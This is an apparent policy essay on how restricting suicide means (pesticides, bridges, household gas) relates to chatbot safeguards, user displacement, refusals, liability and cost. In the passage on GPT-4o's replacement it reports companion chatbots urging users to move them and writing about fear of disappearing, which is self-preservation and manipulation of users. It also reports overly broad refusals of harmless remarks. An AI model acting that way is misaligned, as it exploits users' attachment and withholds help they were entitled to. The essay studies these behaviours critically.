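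After bans on highly hazardous pesticides, overall suicide rates usually fell as well. *Preventing suicide by restricting access to Highly Hazardous Pesticides (HHPs)* (Rubbo, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nine studies from Asia, only five of which measured overall suicide. Three of those five used time-series methods and found decreases, ranging from 7% in Taiwan to 45% in China.

China's bans probably did not cause all of the 45% fall in suicides. Pesticide suicides there fell by 60.5% between 2006 and 2018, which could account for the whole fall only if they had made up about three quarters of all suicides at the start. In the more urban areas, pesticide suicides were already declining before the bans. Taiwan's result is easier to interpret. Pesticides had accounted for about 12% of suicides there, and pesticide suicides in 2020 were 44% lower than expected. If nobody had switched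 to another method, that would lower total suicides by about 5%, close to the 7% that the researchers found.

Taiwan and the Indian state of Kerala were exceptions. Overall suicide did not change in Taiwan in the first full year after its ban on imports and production, and in Kerala it rose by 3% even though pesticide suicides fell by almost half. In Sri Lanka, some people switched methods after bans between 2008 and 2011, but *Suicide prevention through means restriction* reports that the increase in suicides by other methods was much smaller than the fall in pesticide deaths. Overall suicide there fell by 21% in five years.

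| Restriction | Deaths by the restricted means | Deaths elsewhere or by other methods | Wider total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers, nets and closed roads (Pirkis and colleagues) | Down 86% | Up 44% at other sites in the same city | Jumping deaths down 28% |
| Restricted access to well-known sites (Too and colleagues) | Down 91% | No clear change nearby | Deaths by the same method down 23% |
| Less toxic household gas (Lim and colleagues) | Down in all 13 countries | Up in eight, down in two, no clear change in three | From a third lower in England and Wales to a third higher in Belgium |
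| Pesticide bans (Rubbo and colleagues) | Down 28% to 61% in time-series studies | Mostly not reported separately | Down 7% to 45% in three time-series studies |

### What separates these cases

According to *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012*, how much substitution matters depends on how lethal the restricted method is, how lethal the person's alternative is, and how strongly the person intends to die. Restricting a very lethal method can therefore save lives even when some people switch to another, as *Controlling Access to Suicide Means* notes.

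The alternative also has to be accessible and acceptable to the person. *Trends in solids/liquids poisoning suicide rates in Taiwan* found no general substitution when poisoning deaths declined, but still advised governments to check for other methods that were equally accessible and acceptable. Less famous bridges are accessible too, but people seem not to regard them as equivalent.

A fall in the total is also easier to see when the restricted means was common. Gas suicides in England were so numerous that their decline lowered the national rate. In Belgium there were too few for this, so other trends hid any effect the change had. The difference between the two countries is therefore weak evidence about whether people switched to other means.

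Chatbots do badly on most of these tests. Alternatives are free or cheap, take seconds to reach and often do much the same thing. They may also be more dangerous than the original chatbot, whereas the alternatives to a bridge are usually less lethal. However, a user may be attached to one chatbot and have no interest in another, just as some people would consider only one bridge.

### The same models through apps and APIs

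A user can sometimes reach the same model by another route with fewer safeguards. In *Suicide-Related Responses from AI Chatbots through Consumer-Facing Interfaces and APIs*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference the route makes. In February and March 2026 they tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama with 30 questions about suicide, which clinicians had sorted into five levels of risk. For each chatbot, they asked every question 100 times through the public app or website and 100 times through the API, for a total of 30,000 responses. Another language model, which wasn't told where each response came from, then judged whether the response answered the question directly.

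| Questions | Direct answers through apps | Direct answers through APIs |
|---|---|---|
| Very high risk | 4.6% | 24.8% |
| High risk | 48.4% | 80.1% |
| All five levels | 62.2% | 77.4% |

At the highest level of risk, direct answers were more than five times as common through the APIs as through the apps. Much of the apps' caution must therefore come from what the company adds around the model or from the instructions the model receives in the app. A developer who builds a companion app on the API does not get that protection automatically. The developer may add other safeguards, but this study did not test them, so the 24.8% figure applies only to the models themselves.

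Many of the lower-risk questions deserve a direct answer, so giving one is not always harmful. Claude gave direct answers most often (78.1%) and Grok least often (64.5%). Yet in the simulated crises that Liao and colleagues ran a few months later, Claude had the fewest red flags of any product, while Grok had the most of any general-purpose chatbot. The figures for very high-risk questions are more informative, because direct answers to those are much harder to justify.

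People in a crisis may leave a well-protected app for a smaller one that runs on the same model without those protections, though few will use an API themselves. A regulator who tests only the well-known apps would miss this risk, because the model would appear safe in those apps.

### Where users went after Character.AI's ban

Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters on 25 November 2025, according to Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026) in *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*. They also found that half of the most engaged members of the company's official community on Discord, a chat platform, were aged 13 to 17.

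The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) describes teenagers asking on Reddit for alternatives, and small companion sites recruiting there. One developer, whose core users were roughly 16 to 25, said of people leaving Character.AI, "I'm totally trying to capitalise on it." The evidence from bridges may understate how many chatbot users will move, because nobody advertises an unprotected bridge to people who have turned back from a protected one.

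The new sites often had weak protections. Many asked users only to tick a box to confirm their age, and some offered characters built around self-harm or coercion. Developers could read conversations that users believed were private. One developer had set up automatic emails to draw back users who had not written for several days. Another said that stricter age checks would only drive users away. Displacement discourages safeguards because a company that tightens its rules alone can lose customers to one that does not.

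These sites are still small compared with Character.AI, which has had more than 20 million users a month. The largest the Bureau described had 100,000 users, according to its founder, and another had fewer than 400. But the Bureau was writing about dozens of small sites, and some users went to larger services with few restrictions. The Bureau gives no figures for the share of banned teenagers who moved or the number who simply stopped.

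Those who moved also may not have come to more harm. The founder of the site with 100,000 users said people spent an average of about 30 minutes a day on it, compared with the 75 minutes that Blake and colleagues cite for Character.AI. If both figures are right, a typical user who moved may have had worse conversations but fewer of them. The founder also said the heaviest 1% of users spent three to four hours a day there.

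### Moving a companion, or refusing to

Adults with AI companions have faced a similar choice. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model that many of them preferred, with GPT-5. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 13 people in close relationships with chatbots, a survey of 43 and more than 41,000 Reddit posts and comments. The study found that new models and stricter safeguards rarely ended the relationships. Some people stayed and tried to restore the companion they knew, while at least six of the 13 interviewees moved theirs from ChatGPT to another service or to a model on their own computer.

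Not all of the users moved to something riskier. One went to Claude and two to Grok, which ranked at opposite ends of the general-purpose chatbots in tests by Liao and colleagues. Others chose Gemini or Le Chat, a French chatbot. Some liked Grok's relative lack of restrictions, though its manner often put people off. Many interviewees said their companion had encouraged the move, and in some cases it had produced messages about being afraid to disappear. Developers could train models not to write such messages, which might reduce the number of moves users would not otherwise have made.

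Others saw no substitute. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts from a campaign on the social network X to bring back GPT-4o, and found relatively few accounts of people moving elsewhere. Many posters regarded their companion as inseparable from the model. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. Moving the companion to another company's chatbot would have made no sense to that user, so the only remedy was to persuade OpenAI to restore the old model, which it did within days.

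The samples in the two studies have opposite biases, which may explain their apparent disagreement. Lee and colleagues recruited mostly from communities of people with AI companions, and people who had given up on the relationship had probably left those communities. Lai studied posts written over nine days in August by people campaigning for one model, so the sample probably includes few people who had quietly moved elsewhere. Neither study can establish what proportion of users move. Together they suggest that whether a person moves depends on whether they see the companion as a character that any good model could play or as one particular model.

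Some people will turn from AI to other people, as some participants did in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues. A teenager who loses access to a companion chatbot may do the same, and that displacement could be beneficial.

### Open-weight models and the sale of Character.AI

Open-weight models make displacement harder to prevent. Anyone can download such a model and run it on their own equipment, so its developer cannot add safeguards to copies already downloaded or detect a user in crisis. These models are no longer much worse than the leading commercial ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best of them was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

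Running a capable model at home still takes equipment and some skill, which most people in a crisis will not have. They are more likely to use one through a website. The Bureau describes a companion platform that let users connect models of their choice, including open ones without safeguards. A former analyst at Graphika, which studies online networks, said some users were also forming groups to build unrestricted chatbots.

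Users may also have to move because a company fails. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction, bidding more than $32 million, subject to court approval, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The company says the service will keep running and users' data will transfer with it, except for the accounts and data of under-18s.

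If so, most adults will have no immediate need to move to another service. The new owner could strengthen the safeguards, weaken them to win back users, or close the service and send millions of people elsewhere at once. There isn't enough evidence to blame the bankruptcy on the ban for under-18s, since the company also faced lawsuits over the deaths of young users. But other companies may blame the ban anyway and hesitate to restrict their own products.

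### A simple model of displacement

A short formula gives the share of harm that a safeguard prevents once displacement is taken into account:

share of harm prevented = b(1 − s × r)

Here b is the share of the original harm that the safeguard blocks, s is the share of people in the blocked cases who move to a substitute, and r is the substitute's risk of harm relative to the original product. Suppose a chatbot would have harmed 100 people in a year and a safeguard blocks 80 of those cases, so b is 0.8. If 30% of the 80 move, 24 people use the substitute. If the substitute is one and a half times as risky, harm equivalent to 36 of the original cases reappears. The safeguard then prevents a net 80 − 36 = 44 cases, or 44% of the original harm.

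If 60% move to a product that is twice as risky, the equivalent of 96 cases reappears there. The safeguard has then increased total harm by 16%, even though the company could truthfully report an 80% drop in harm on its own product. All the numbers in this table are hypothetical.

| Situation | b | s | r | Share of harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some users move to a riskier product | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.44 |
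| Most users move to a much riskier product | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2 | −0.16 |
| Most users move to a much safer product | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.70 |
| A narrower safeguard drives few users away | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.43 |

A safeguard does net harm when s × r is greater than 1. If the substitute is twice as risky as the original, this happens when more than half of the people affected move to it. The strength of the safeguard, b, changes the size of the net effect but not whether it is good or bad. The last row of the table shows that a narrower safeguard can prevent almost as much harm as a stricter one if it gives people less reason to leave.

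The same formula applies to the bridges. In the averages from Pirkis and colleagues, restrictions prevented a little over 60% of the deaths that used to occur at the restricted sites, and deaths at other sites offset about 27% of those prevented, so s × r was about 0.27. The newer results from Too and colleagues would put s × r for nearby sites close to zero. Neither figure is a sensible guess for chatbots, because the alternatives to a chatbot are so different from the alternatives to a bridge.

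No published study appears to have measured s or r for chatbots. Test results from Liao and colleagues show that r could vary widely. Grok had five times as many conversations with at least five red flags as GPT-5.5 did, so a user who switched between them would meet far more or far fewer harmful replies, depending on the direction. But nobody knows how closely harm to users follows the number of harmful replies.

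Counting everyone who leaves would also give the wrong value for s. If 20% of all users move after a restriction, but 60% of those in danger do, then s is 0.6. To measure s and r properly, researchers would need to enrol users before a restriction and record which products they used afterwards, for how long, and how they were doing. The destinations matter because a few people on a very dangerous product can come to more harm in total than many on a safer one. If 40% of those affected move to a product with an r of 0.3 and another 10% move to one with an r of 3, the smaller group accounts for most of the harm that reappears (0.30 compared with 0.12).

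### Measures that would reduce displacement

Too and colleagues recommend also protecting nearby sites where people have died. For chatbots, the equivalent is to improve the products users are likely to move to.

Rules for API customers would lower r for products that run on the leading models. Developers could train more of the protection into the model itself, so that the protection remains when others build apps on the model. They could also require customers with companion apps to detect crises, check ages and submit to tests, and cut off those who fail. A hospital or a research group may have good reasons to need direct answers about suicide, so a requirement that depends on the product's purpose would make more sense than one setting for everybody.

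App stores could refuse to list companion apps that fail basic tests. This would lower s by making the riskiest substitutes harder to find, and it would give developers a commercial reason to improve their apps. However, people could still use many companion services through a web browser.

Industry-wide standards could lower both s and r. If every major chatbot withholds the same dangerous information, a user refused by one has less reason to try another and is less likely to get the information by doing so. This is closer to detoxifying a country's gas supply than to putting a barrier on one bridge. But a mistake in the standard would affect every product at once and leave users without a better alternative.

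Small developers will be the hardest to regulate. The four the Bureau interviewed worked from Paris, London, Canada and Romania, so a law in one American state might have little practical effect on them. In Britain, campaigners told the Bureau that small but risky platforms were escaping regulation through gaps in the Online Safety Act, its main law on harmful online content. Even a well-enforced international standard would not remove the open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Such a standard could still make dangerous substitutes less visible and less convenient, and the experience with bridges suggests that many people will not look for a substitute they do not already know.

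## What do restrictions take away?

Some people who lose access to a chatbot will not look for another, so the restriction removes any help it gave them along with any harm. Critics of blunt safeguards consider this the main weakness of the comparison with bridges, because a suicidal person may lose the only support they use when a chatbot refuses to talk or disappears.

The critics' strongest argument is that some users have few alternatives. In RAND's survey, most of the young people who had sought emotional help from a chatbot had told nobody. Jess Miers, a law professor, and Ray Yeh, a law student, write in Transformer that nearly half of Americans with a known mental health condition never seek help. Some are ashamed, and some fear that a doctor or helpline will intervene without their consent. In fields such as aviation, treatment can put a career at risk. Others think a crisis line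 is too much for a passing thought. If the chatbot turns these people away, they may go back to telling nobody.

Blunt safeguards also affect many people who are in no danger. In the earlier hypothetical example, ending every flagged conversation would mistakenly cut off nearly seven people for each person in crisis. A second check made more than half of the flags correct, so this objection weakens as detection improves. It hardly applies to a safeguard that withholds details of suicide methods but lets the conversation continue.

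### Evidence that chatbots help

Thirty students said that Replika, a companion app, stopped them from attempting suicide. They were among 1,006 student users surveyed in late 2021 by Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*. The survey did not ask about this, so others may have had the same experience without mentioning it. About 63% of the students described at least one benefit, such as companionship or a positive change in their lives. More said Replika encouraged their contact with other people (23%) than said it replaced that contact (8%), though most mentioned neither.

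The survey cannot show how many lives Replika saved. It had no comparison group, and many suicidal crises pass without a chatbot. It was open only to people who had used the app for more than a month, which excluded anyone who had quit sooner because the app was useless or made them feel worse. It also could not include anyone who had died. Maples and colleagues warn of selection bias. The app has also changed since 2021, when it combined AI-generated replies with scripts by clinical psychologists.

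At the time, Replika already had a safeguard that immediately referred users to a crisis line or similar service when they typed keywords about depression, suicidal thoughts or abuse. The 30 students therefore credited a product that made these referrals, which suggests that a chatbot can make them and still support its users. Their accounts are stronger evidence against safeguards that end conversations than against safeguards in general.

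The evidence that chatbots help is firmer for milder problems. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review, cites a randomised trial of Woebot, a chatbot designed for mental health, in which symptoms of depression fell by 0.44 standard deviations within two weeks. It also cites a test of 29 commercially available chatbots, none of which responded adequately to a crisis. A chatbot can evidently relieve low mood and still be unsafe for someone who is suicidal, so a rule that treats the two situations alike will be wrong for one of them.

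### How people experience refusals

Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, studied how people seeking mental health support experience a chatbot's refusals. They surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. They counted tactful changes of subject as refusals, as well as flat statements that the chatbot could not help.

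The survey results were less negative than the interviews. Participants rated example refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. The average was 3.64 among users and 4.07 among professionals, both close to the midpoint. The two groups together rated the long-term effects more favourably than the short-term ones (4.07 against 3.49). The examples came from news reports and Reddit, where people mostly post about bad experiences, so typical refusals might have scored higher. Only 13 of the users had received a refusal themselves.

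In the interviews, one user described feeling shame when the safeguards first appeared, and another felt they were losing a friend. When a third remarked that alcohol was more tiring with age, the chatbot said it could not give medical advice and recommended a doctor. The user began to wonder what it was doing with the information. Another user was thinking about a prayer ritual when the chatbot said it could not break curses. In most of these refusals, the chatbot misread a harmless remark. They are good evidence against overly broad triggers, but little evidence about whether chatbots should refuse to give information on suicide methods.

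Softer wording did not always help. One experienced user preferred a blunt refusal because it at least showed that a safeguard had been triggered. When the chatbot worked stock phrases into an otherwise warm reply, she found it harder to tell what was happening, and the phrases spoiled the voice she relied on. A company that replaces flat refusals with tactful evasion may please new users but lose the trust of long-standing ones.

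Whether a referral helped depended partly on what the user could reach. One user, who lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, was angry at the time but later thought ChatGPT had been right. Another avoided the 988 line because they feared the police would come. According to Transformer, 988 describes police involvement as a last resort. In the studies of crisis lines mentioned earlier, callers were less distressed after the conversation.

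The professionals generally supported referral, though one said that a bare telephone number could make people feel the AI was "hanging up on them". Another said that someone in distress might take any reply badly, so referral was the safest default. Therapists also upset clients when they act on a suicidal disclosure, but they can try to repair the relationship at the next appointment, whereas chatbots have no comparable way to recover a user's trust.

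The interviews included only six users, all American volunteers, and Tang and colleagues did not measure whether refusals changed anyone's risk. A refusal can be unpleasant and still protect someone. But a person who feels dismissed may also stop disclosing, and then the chatbot will not detect the danger or alert anyone to it.

### Does liability make chatbots too cautious?

Miers and Yeh blame the law for some of this bluntness. A company cannot know which conversations will later be linked to a death, and it expects to be sued over the ones that are. They predict that it will protect itself by giving out a helpline number at any sign of distress or ending the conversation, even when this leaves the user worse off. They also predict that it will invest less in detecting and responding to suicide risk, because any attempt to help could lead to a lawsuit. They want lawmakers to consider shielding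 companies from some of this liability.

Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* argues from a precedent from the early internet. A court ruling against the online service Prodigy had exposed companies that moderated users' posts to more liability than companies that did nothing. Congress removed that penalty with Section 230, which protects websites from most liability for what their users write. On this view, similar protection would free chatbot companies to build better detection and handovers to people.

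Liability can also reward better responses. A company that must pay when its chatbot encourages self-harm has a reason to hire clinicians, test long conversations and fund handovers, and a liability shield would weaken that reason. One reader commenting on the Techdirt article objected that a physical product with the same record would be off the shelves, however useful some people found it. The Section 230 comparison is also imperfect, because that law protects websites from liability for other people's words, while a chatbot's replies come from the company's own product.

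Which effect is stronger depends on what courts treat as a failure. A family can show a jury the transcript of a harmful reply, but when a chatbot turns someone away, the transcript contains only a polite referral, and nobody may connect it with what happened next. Liability alone therefore probably favours too much caution. Lawmakers could correct this without shielding companies from liability in general. They could set a clinical standard that treats abruptly ending a conversation as a failure, as well as giving a dangerous reply, and protect companies that meet it. Oregon's requirement to follow clinical best practices is a step in that direction.

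Neither article tests the prediction by comparing chatbots before and after a law or a lawsuit. Companies' known behaviour suggests that legal risk does not force them all to respond in the same way. In February 2026, Gemini was ending high-risk conversations, while ChatGPT was continuing them even though OpenAI had already been sued.

### When a companion changes or disappears

A refusal interrupts one conversation, but a company can also change or withdraw the whole companion. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) collects 30 such disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. Eleven removed a companion, a model or an entire service. Others limited how long people could talk or what they could talk about. Half of the 30 had a safety or compliance reason, a broad category that includes both Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for under-18s and its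 removal of characters after copyright claims.

Do and colleagues had enough data to analyse 19 of the disruptions. They gathered 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 Reddit communities, from the 90 days before each disruption and the 14 days after. Software classified each post by whether its language expressed anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts. A statistical model estimated how far the daily share of such posts jumped when the disruption began, and whether the trend in that share changed afterwards. The model allowed for earlier trends and for changes in three unrelated communities, including one about films.

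| Expression in posts | Immediate change in odds, average disruption | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | Up 11.5% | Down 1% to up 25% |
| Anxiety | Up 10.1% | Up 0.3% to up 21% |
| Stress | Up 5.8% | Up 0.2% to up 12% |

The odds are the share of posts that express something divided by the share that do not. If 2% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before a disruption, a rise of 11.5% in the odds would bring the share to about 2.2%. The interval for suicidal thoughts just includes zero, meaning no change. Do and colleagues still count it as a rise because their test limits to 5% the expected share of findings that point in the wrong direction, and does not require every interval to exclude zero. Depression and loneliness did not clearly rise after the average disruption.

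The study followed people's language for only two weeks. Stress faded by about 0.4% a day, and at that pace the initial rise would take about 15 days to disappear. Anxiety and suicidal expression did not clearly decline after the average disruption, so nobody knows how long those increases lasted.

Losing something that sustained the relationship, such as a familiar model or romantic role-play, made the immediate response worse. Right after these disruptions, the odds of suicidal expression were 46% higher than after milder ones, and the odds of loneliness were 35% higher. A lack of practical help with the change, such as a way to save conversations or keep using the old model for a while, also made the response worse. Without such help, the odds of loneliness were 49% higher and those of depression 8% higher. The relative odds of loneliness then fell by almost 4% a day, which would close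 the gap in about ten days.

A lack of advance notice made no clear difference at first, but the odds of depressive language then rose by an extra 1.4% a day. Disruptions aimed at vulnerable groups, such as children, did not have clearly worse effects. With only 19 events, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

### Why these posts are not a count of harms

The software classified posts, so these percentages don't measure how many people became suicidal. A few distressed people who post more often can raise the share without anyone else feeling worse. People who post about a companion are probably more attached to it than most users are. Some posts may also be about the events that led to a restriction. Character.AI announced its ban under legal pressure that followed the suicide of a 14-year-old user, and people discussing that death would naturally mention suicide. If a disruption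 didn't completely cut off access to the companion, the study included it only when users had already reacted badly, which probably makes the average response look larger.

The study also did not estimate the effects of safety and commercial changes separately. The 11.5% figure therefore does not isolate the negative effects of safeguards, and it leaves out any harm they prevented.

Distress after a product is withdrawn may also mean either that a person has lost real support, or that they were dependent on the product and will be better off without it after a difficult couple of weeks. The people who became slightly less lonely without AI in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues had volunteered to give it up, so their experience is weak evidence of how someone would react to losing a companion without having agreed to it.

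### What teenagers say about age limits

Both kinds of loss appear in the Reddit posts studied in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026). The paper analyses 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts about relationships with AI companions. An AI model judged the posts likely to come from people aged 13 to 17, so the ages are estimates. The published quotations are paraphrased to protect the writers' privacy.

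One writer said an app had helped them manage their mental health but was now off limits because they were a minor. Another said that many teenagers used these apps for comfort and creativity, and that sexual content was not the main attraction. Some supported protecting minors but wanted narrower restrictions, such as blocking sexual material while leaving emotional support in place. They also wanted time to adjust and alternatives. One user left a platform that had asked for a face scan to check their age, because they feared being hacked or identified.

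The same collection contains some of the best arguments for restrictions. Users described giving up sleep, schoolwork and friends. One had a panic attack on finding the site down, and another said a character kept using sexual language after learning the user was underage. Companions sometimes acted upset when a user planned to be away. Because the researchers searched for signs of attachment, distress and overuse, the number of posts describing comfort or harm does not show how common either is. But the posts show that one product can both comfort and harm the same teenager, and a rule on access alone cannot separate the comfort from the harm.

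### The antidepressant parallel

Medicine has faced a similar choice over antidepressants for young people, because the drugs can relieve depression but may increase suicidal thoughts in some patients. In October 2004 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put its strongest warning on them. *Duty to Warn* (Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry, 2020) describes the evidence behind the warning. Across 23 trials in young people, the odds of suicidal thoughts or behaviour were 1.71 times as high on antidepressants as on a placebo (95% confidence interval 1.14 to 2.77). Nobody in the trials died by suicide, but most of the trials excluded people who were already suicidal.

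The research that Steeg and colleagues reviewed suggests that limits on prescribing antidepressants to young people did not reduce suicide, and some researchers think the American warning did harm by discouraging treatment. *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (2024), a systematic review led by Stephen Soumerai, found 34 studies and relied on the 11 that met its standards for research design. The Hospitalist, a medical news publication, reported that after the warnings, visits to doctors for depression fell by 20% to 40% and antidepressant use fell by 20% to 50%, while suicides and poisonings with psychiatric drugs rose abruptly.

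*Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians* rejects this argument, as Spielmans and colleagues did earlier. An influential 2007 study attributed a rise in youth suicide between 2003 and 2004 to the warning, but the warning came only in October 2004 and the rate hardly changed in 2005. Another study used poisonings with psychiatric drugs as a proxy for suicide attempts, which other specialists had called a poor measure. In that study, the share of young people taking antidepressants changed by less than one percentage point.

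That last figure is consistent with a large relative fall, because few young people take the drugs. A fall from 2% to 1.4%, for example, would be only 0.6 percentage points but a 30% relative drop. The 2024 review excluded weaker studies, which addresses part of the criticism. But all this research is observational and cannot rule out other causes of the rise in suicides, so harm from lost treatment is plausible but unproven.

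The fall in visits to doctors is the most useful warning for chatbot policy. The FDA wanted doctors to watch young patients more closely, but apparently fewer of them saw a doctor about depression at all. A chatbot safeguard that sends people to human care could fail the same way if they leave the chatbot and never reach that care. The risk may be greater for chatbots, because a doctor who withholds a drug can offer the patient something else. The benefits people lose when a companion chatbot changes are also mostly unmeasured, whereas antidepressants went through placebo-controlled trials.

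### Restricting with less loss

Companies and lawmakers can reduce the loss by limiting particular functions rather than the whole product. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues for targeted safeguards and parental controls over blanket bans and legal time limits. Ambrose, who writes for a technology policy think tank, also tells lawmakers not to "scapegoat sycophancy". That advice is hard to accept because a narrow restriction still has to cover the harmful behaviour, and in the experiments a flattering chatbot made people less satisfied with their real social lives.

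Even narrow limits can hurt people who are already attached to an AI companion. When Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, some users mourned their companions even though they could still talk to them. Do and colleagues judged that all five of the restrictions on what users could discuss had interrupted something important to the relationship. Withholding details of suicide methods is unlikely to have that effect. Limits on romantic role-play and simulated affection are least painful if they are set when a person opens an account, before a relationship has formed.

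Existing users need notice and a gradual change. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt less loss when they knew beforehand that an interaction with an AI would end, especially if they were strongly attached to it. Character.AI made its change partly gradual by limiting under-18s to two hours a day before it ended their open-ended chats. Companies can also let people save their conversations and stop the companion from pleading with them to stay. But when the danger is urgent, such as when a chatbot has begun to encourage self-harm, the company needs to correct it the same day, without waiting to give notice.

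Refusals can be less hurtful too. The people Tang and colleagues interviewed wanted chatbots to explain their limits before a sensitive conversation, and to ask what a user means before refusing. They preferred wording that attributed the limit to the system and did not imply that the user had done something wrong. One suggested a "listening mode", in which a user could keep writing while the chatbot did not give advice. This would preserve an outlet, but it could also leave someone in acute danger writing to a machine, so it would have to include a way to reach a person.

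That route to human help has to work for the particular user. One professional suggested asking which of two crisis services the person would be more likely to use, since even a small choice can restore some sense of control. Another wanted the chatbot to ask later whom the user had called and, if the answer was nobody, to encourage them to call then. A third suggested that a human service might call the user back, if users could properly share their number. All three suggestions keep the chatbot in contact until someone else has taken over.

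## Where does effort prevent the most harm?

Money spent on counsellors who take over from chatbots when users are in crisis cannot also go to clinics, cash payments or enforcement against companies. The choice between these measures therefore depends largely on how much harm each prevents for the same money. Economists have estimated the cost of preventing a death with a bridge barrier, but they have rarely made such estimates for social policies, and nobody appears to have published one for chatbot safeguards.

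### Six criteria

| | Safeguards in the product | Social policy | Rules on companies' incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Wide within one product, since a single change covers every user, but people on other apps get nothing | Widest, since income and health coverage matter to people whether or not they use chatbots | Wide if the law covers small developers, and it includes gradual harm that crisis safeguards miss |
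| Speed | Fast, because a company can change its chatbot in days, though a law takes longer | Mixed, because suicides can fall within a year of the first payments but adoption may take many years | Medium, because one law can bind the largest companies but lawsuits drag on |
| Cost | Probably low per user, but users who lose help also bear a cost | High for the public budget, though much of the money goes to people who need it | Low for governments, while companies lose revenue and may start charging |
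| Durability | Weak, because the next model may behave differently | Fairly strong while the funding lasts | Strong if the rule survives lobbying, because the company then has its own reason to keep the product safe |
| Fairness between groups | Uneven, because users of well-protected products gain most and people with few other sources of support may lose most | Strong, because most of the benefit goes to poorer people | Mixed, because heavy users gain protection but new charges would hurt poorer users first |
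| Certainty of effect | High that replies can improve, low that deaths will fall | Moderate for money and adult suicide, low for loneliness and for harm linked to chatbots | Low, because the best evidence comes from alcohol and tobacco |

How much each criterion matters depends on the harm. If a chatbot has begun encouraging self-harm, speed matters most, and only the company can act the same day. For dependence that builds up over two years, durability matters more, and a rule that changes what the company earns from heavy use looks better than a safeguard that the next update may remove.

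Fairness is hard to judge because researchers have seldom measured it, even for limits on physical means. Steeg and colleagues expect barriers at high places to protect men more than women and limits on common medicines to do the reverse. In the UK, more than eight in ten patients who come to hospital after intentional paracetamol poisoning are women. Chatbot safeguards could be just as uneven. A measure might reduce harm on average because it protects adults, even though it drives teenagers to a worse app.

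### What it costs to prevent a death at a bridge

The most useful estimate comes from Bandara, Pirkis and colleagues (2022), whose *Cost-effectiveness of Installing Barriers at Bridge and Cliff Sites for Suicide Prevention* modelled barriers at seven Australian bridges where 54 people had died in five years. They pooled ten earlier studies, which implied that barriers would cut those deaths by 84%. Construction would cost about $10.5 million a bridge, and maintenance would bring the total for all seven to $114 million over ten years. In that time the barriers would prevent about 100 suicides (95% uncertainty interval 65 to 110), at a cost of roughly $1.1 million for each death prevented. Over five years that figure would be $1.7 million, because most of the spending comes at the start.

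Bandara and colleagues valued each life at $3.1 million, following Australian government guidance, and calculated a return of $2.40 for every dollar spent. That return reflects what society is willing to pay to reduce the risk of death, so no treasury would receive it as money. The return falls to $0.50 if the calculation counts only the years people live within the ten-year period. That seems too strict, because it credits saving someone in the ninth year with only about one more year of life, and most people who survive a crisis live much longer.

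The estimate has weaknesses. Bandara and colleagues took construction costs from news reports, and they assumed no displacement because deaths at nearby sites had not changed in the pooled studies (ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.20). But they found that the bridge barriers would break even if they prevented only 41 deaths in ten years, less than half the number expected. They had much less evidence for cliffs. Their central estimate was 53 deaths prevented at 19 sites, but the interval ran from 30 additional deaths to 101 fewer.

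Projects can cost far more than planners expect. Before the Golden Gate Bridge had its net, *Analysis of the cost effectiveness of a suicide barrier* put the 20-year cost at $51.6 million, or about $180,000 for each of a projected 286 lives saved. One of its two authors sat on the board of the foundation that campaigned for the barrier. Bridge officials later estimated $76 million, the lowest bid was $142 million, and the net cost $224 million, according to Local News Matters. That is about $780,000 for each of the same 286 lives.

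The deaths recorded since then allow a rough check. In the net's first two full years, there were about 24 fewer deaths a year than the earlier average of 30. If that continued for 20 years and nobody died elsewhere instead, the cost would be about $470,000 per death prevented. If everyone the net stopped made an attempt by another method, as the original analysis assumed, the cost would be about $980,000. Merli and Costanza consider that assumption conservative because most studies have found little substitution. Neither figure includes maintenance.

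The cost of preventing a death also depends on how many people die at a site. *Surgical health policy advocacy and suicide prevention* (Austin, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a total that works out to eight or nine deaths a year at the Coronado Bridge in San Diego. California plans to build a $145 million barrier there by 2028, according to *Coastal Commission OKs suicide barrier for Coronado Bridge* (Murga, 2026). If the barrier prevents seven deaths a year for 20 years, it will cost about $1 million per death prevented. At a bridge with one death a year, the same barrier would cost more than $7 million per death prevented.

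Authorities can save money by adding a suicide barrier while doing other work on a bridge. The Australian state of Victoria built one while widening and strengthening a bridge, and *Structural intervention at one bridge decreases the overall jumping suicide rate* suggests this approach where a separate project would be too expensive. The American Foundation for Suicide Prevention's *Bridge barriers* takes a similar position. Chatbot companies have this opportunity more often than bridge authorities because they replace their models frequently. A protection added in the next round of training should cost less than an emergency fix after release.

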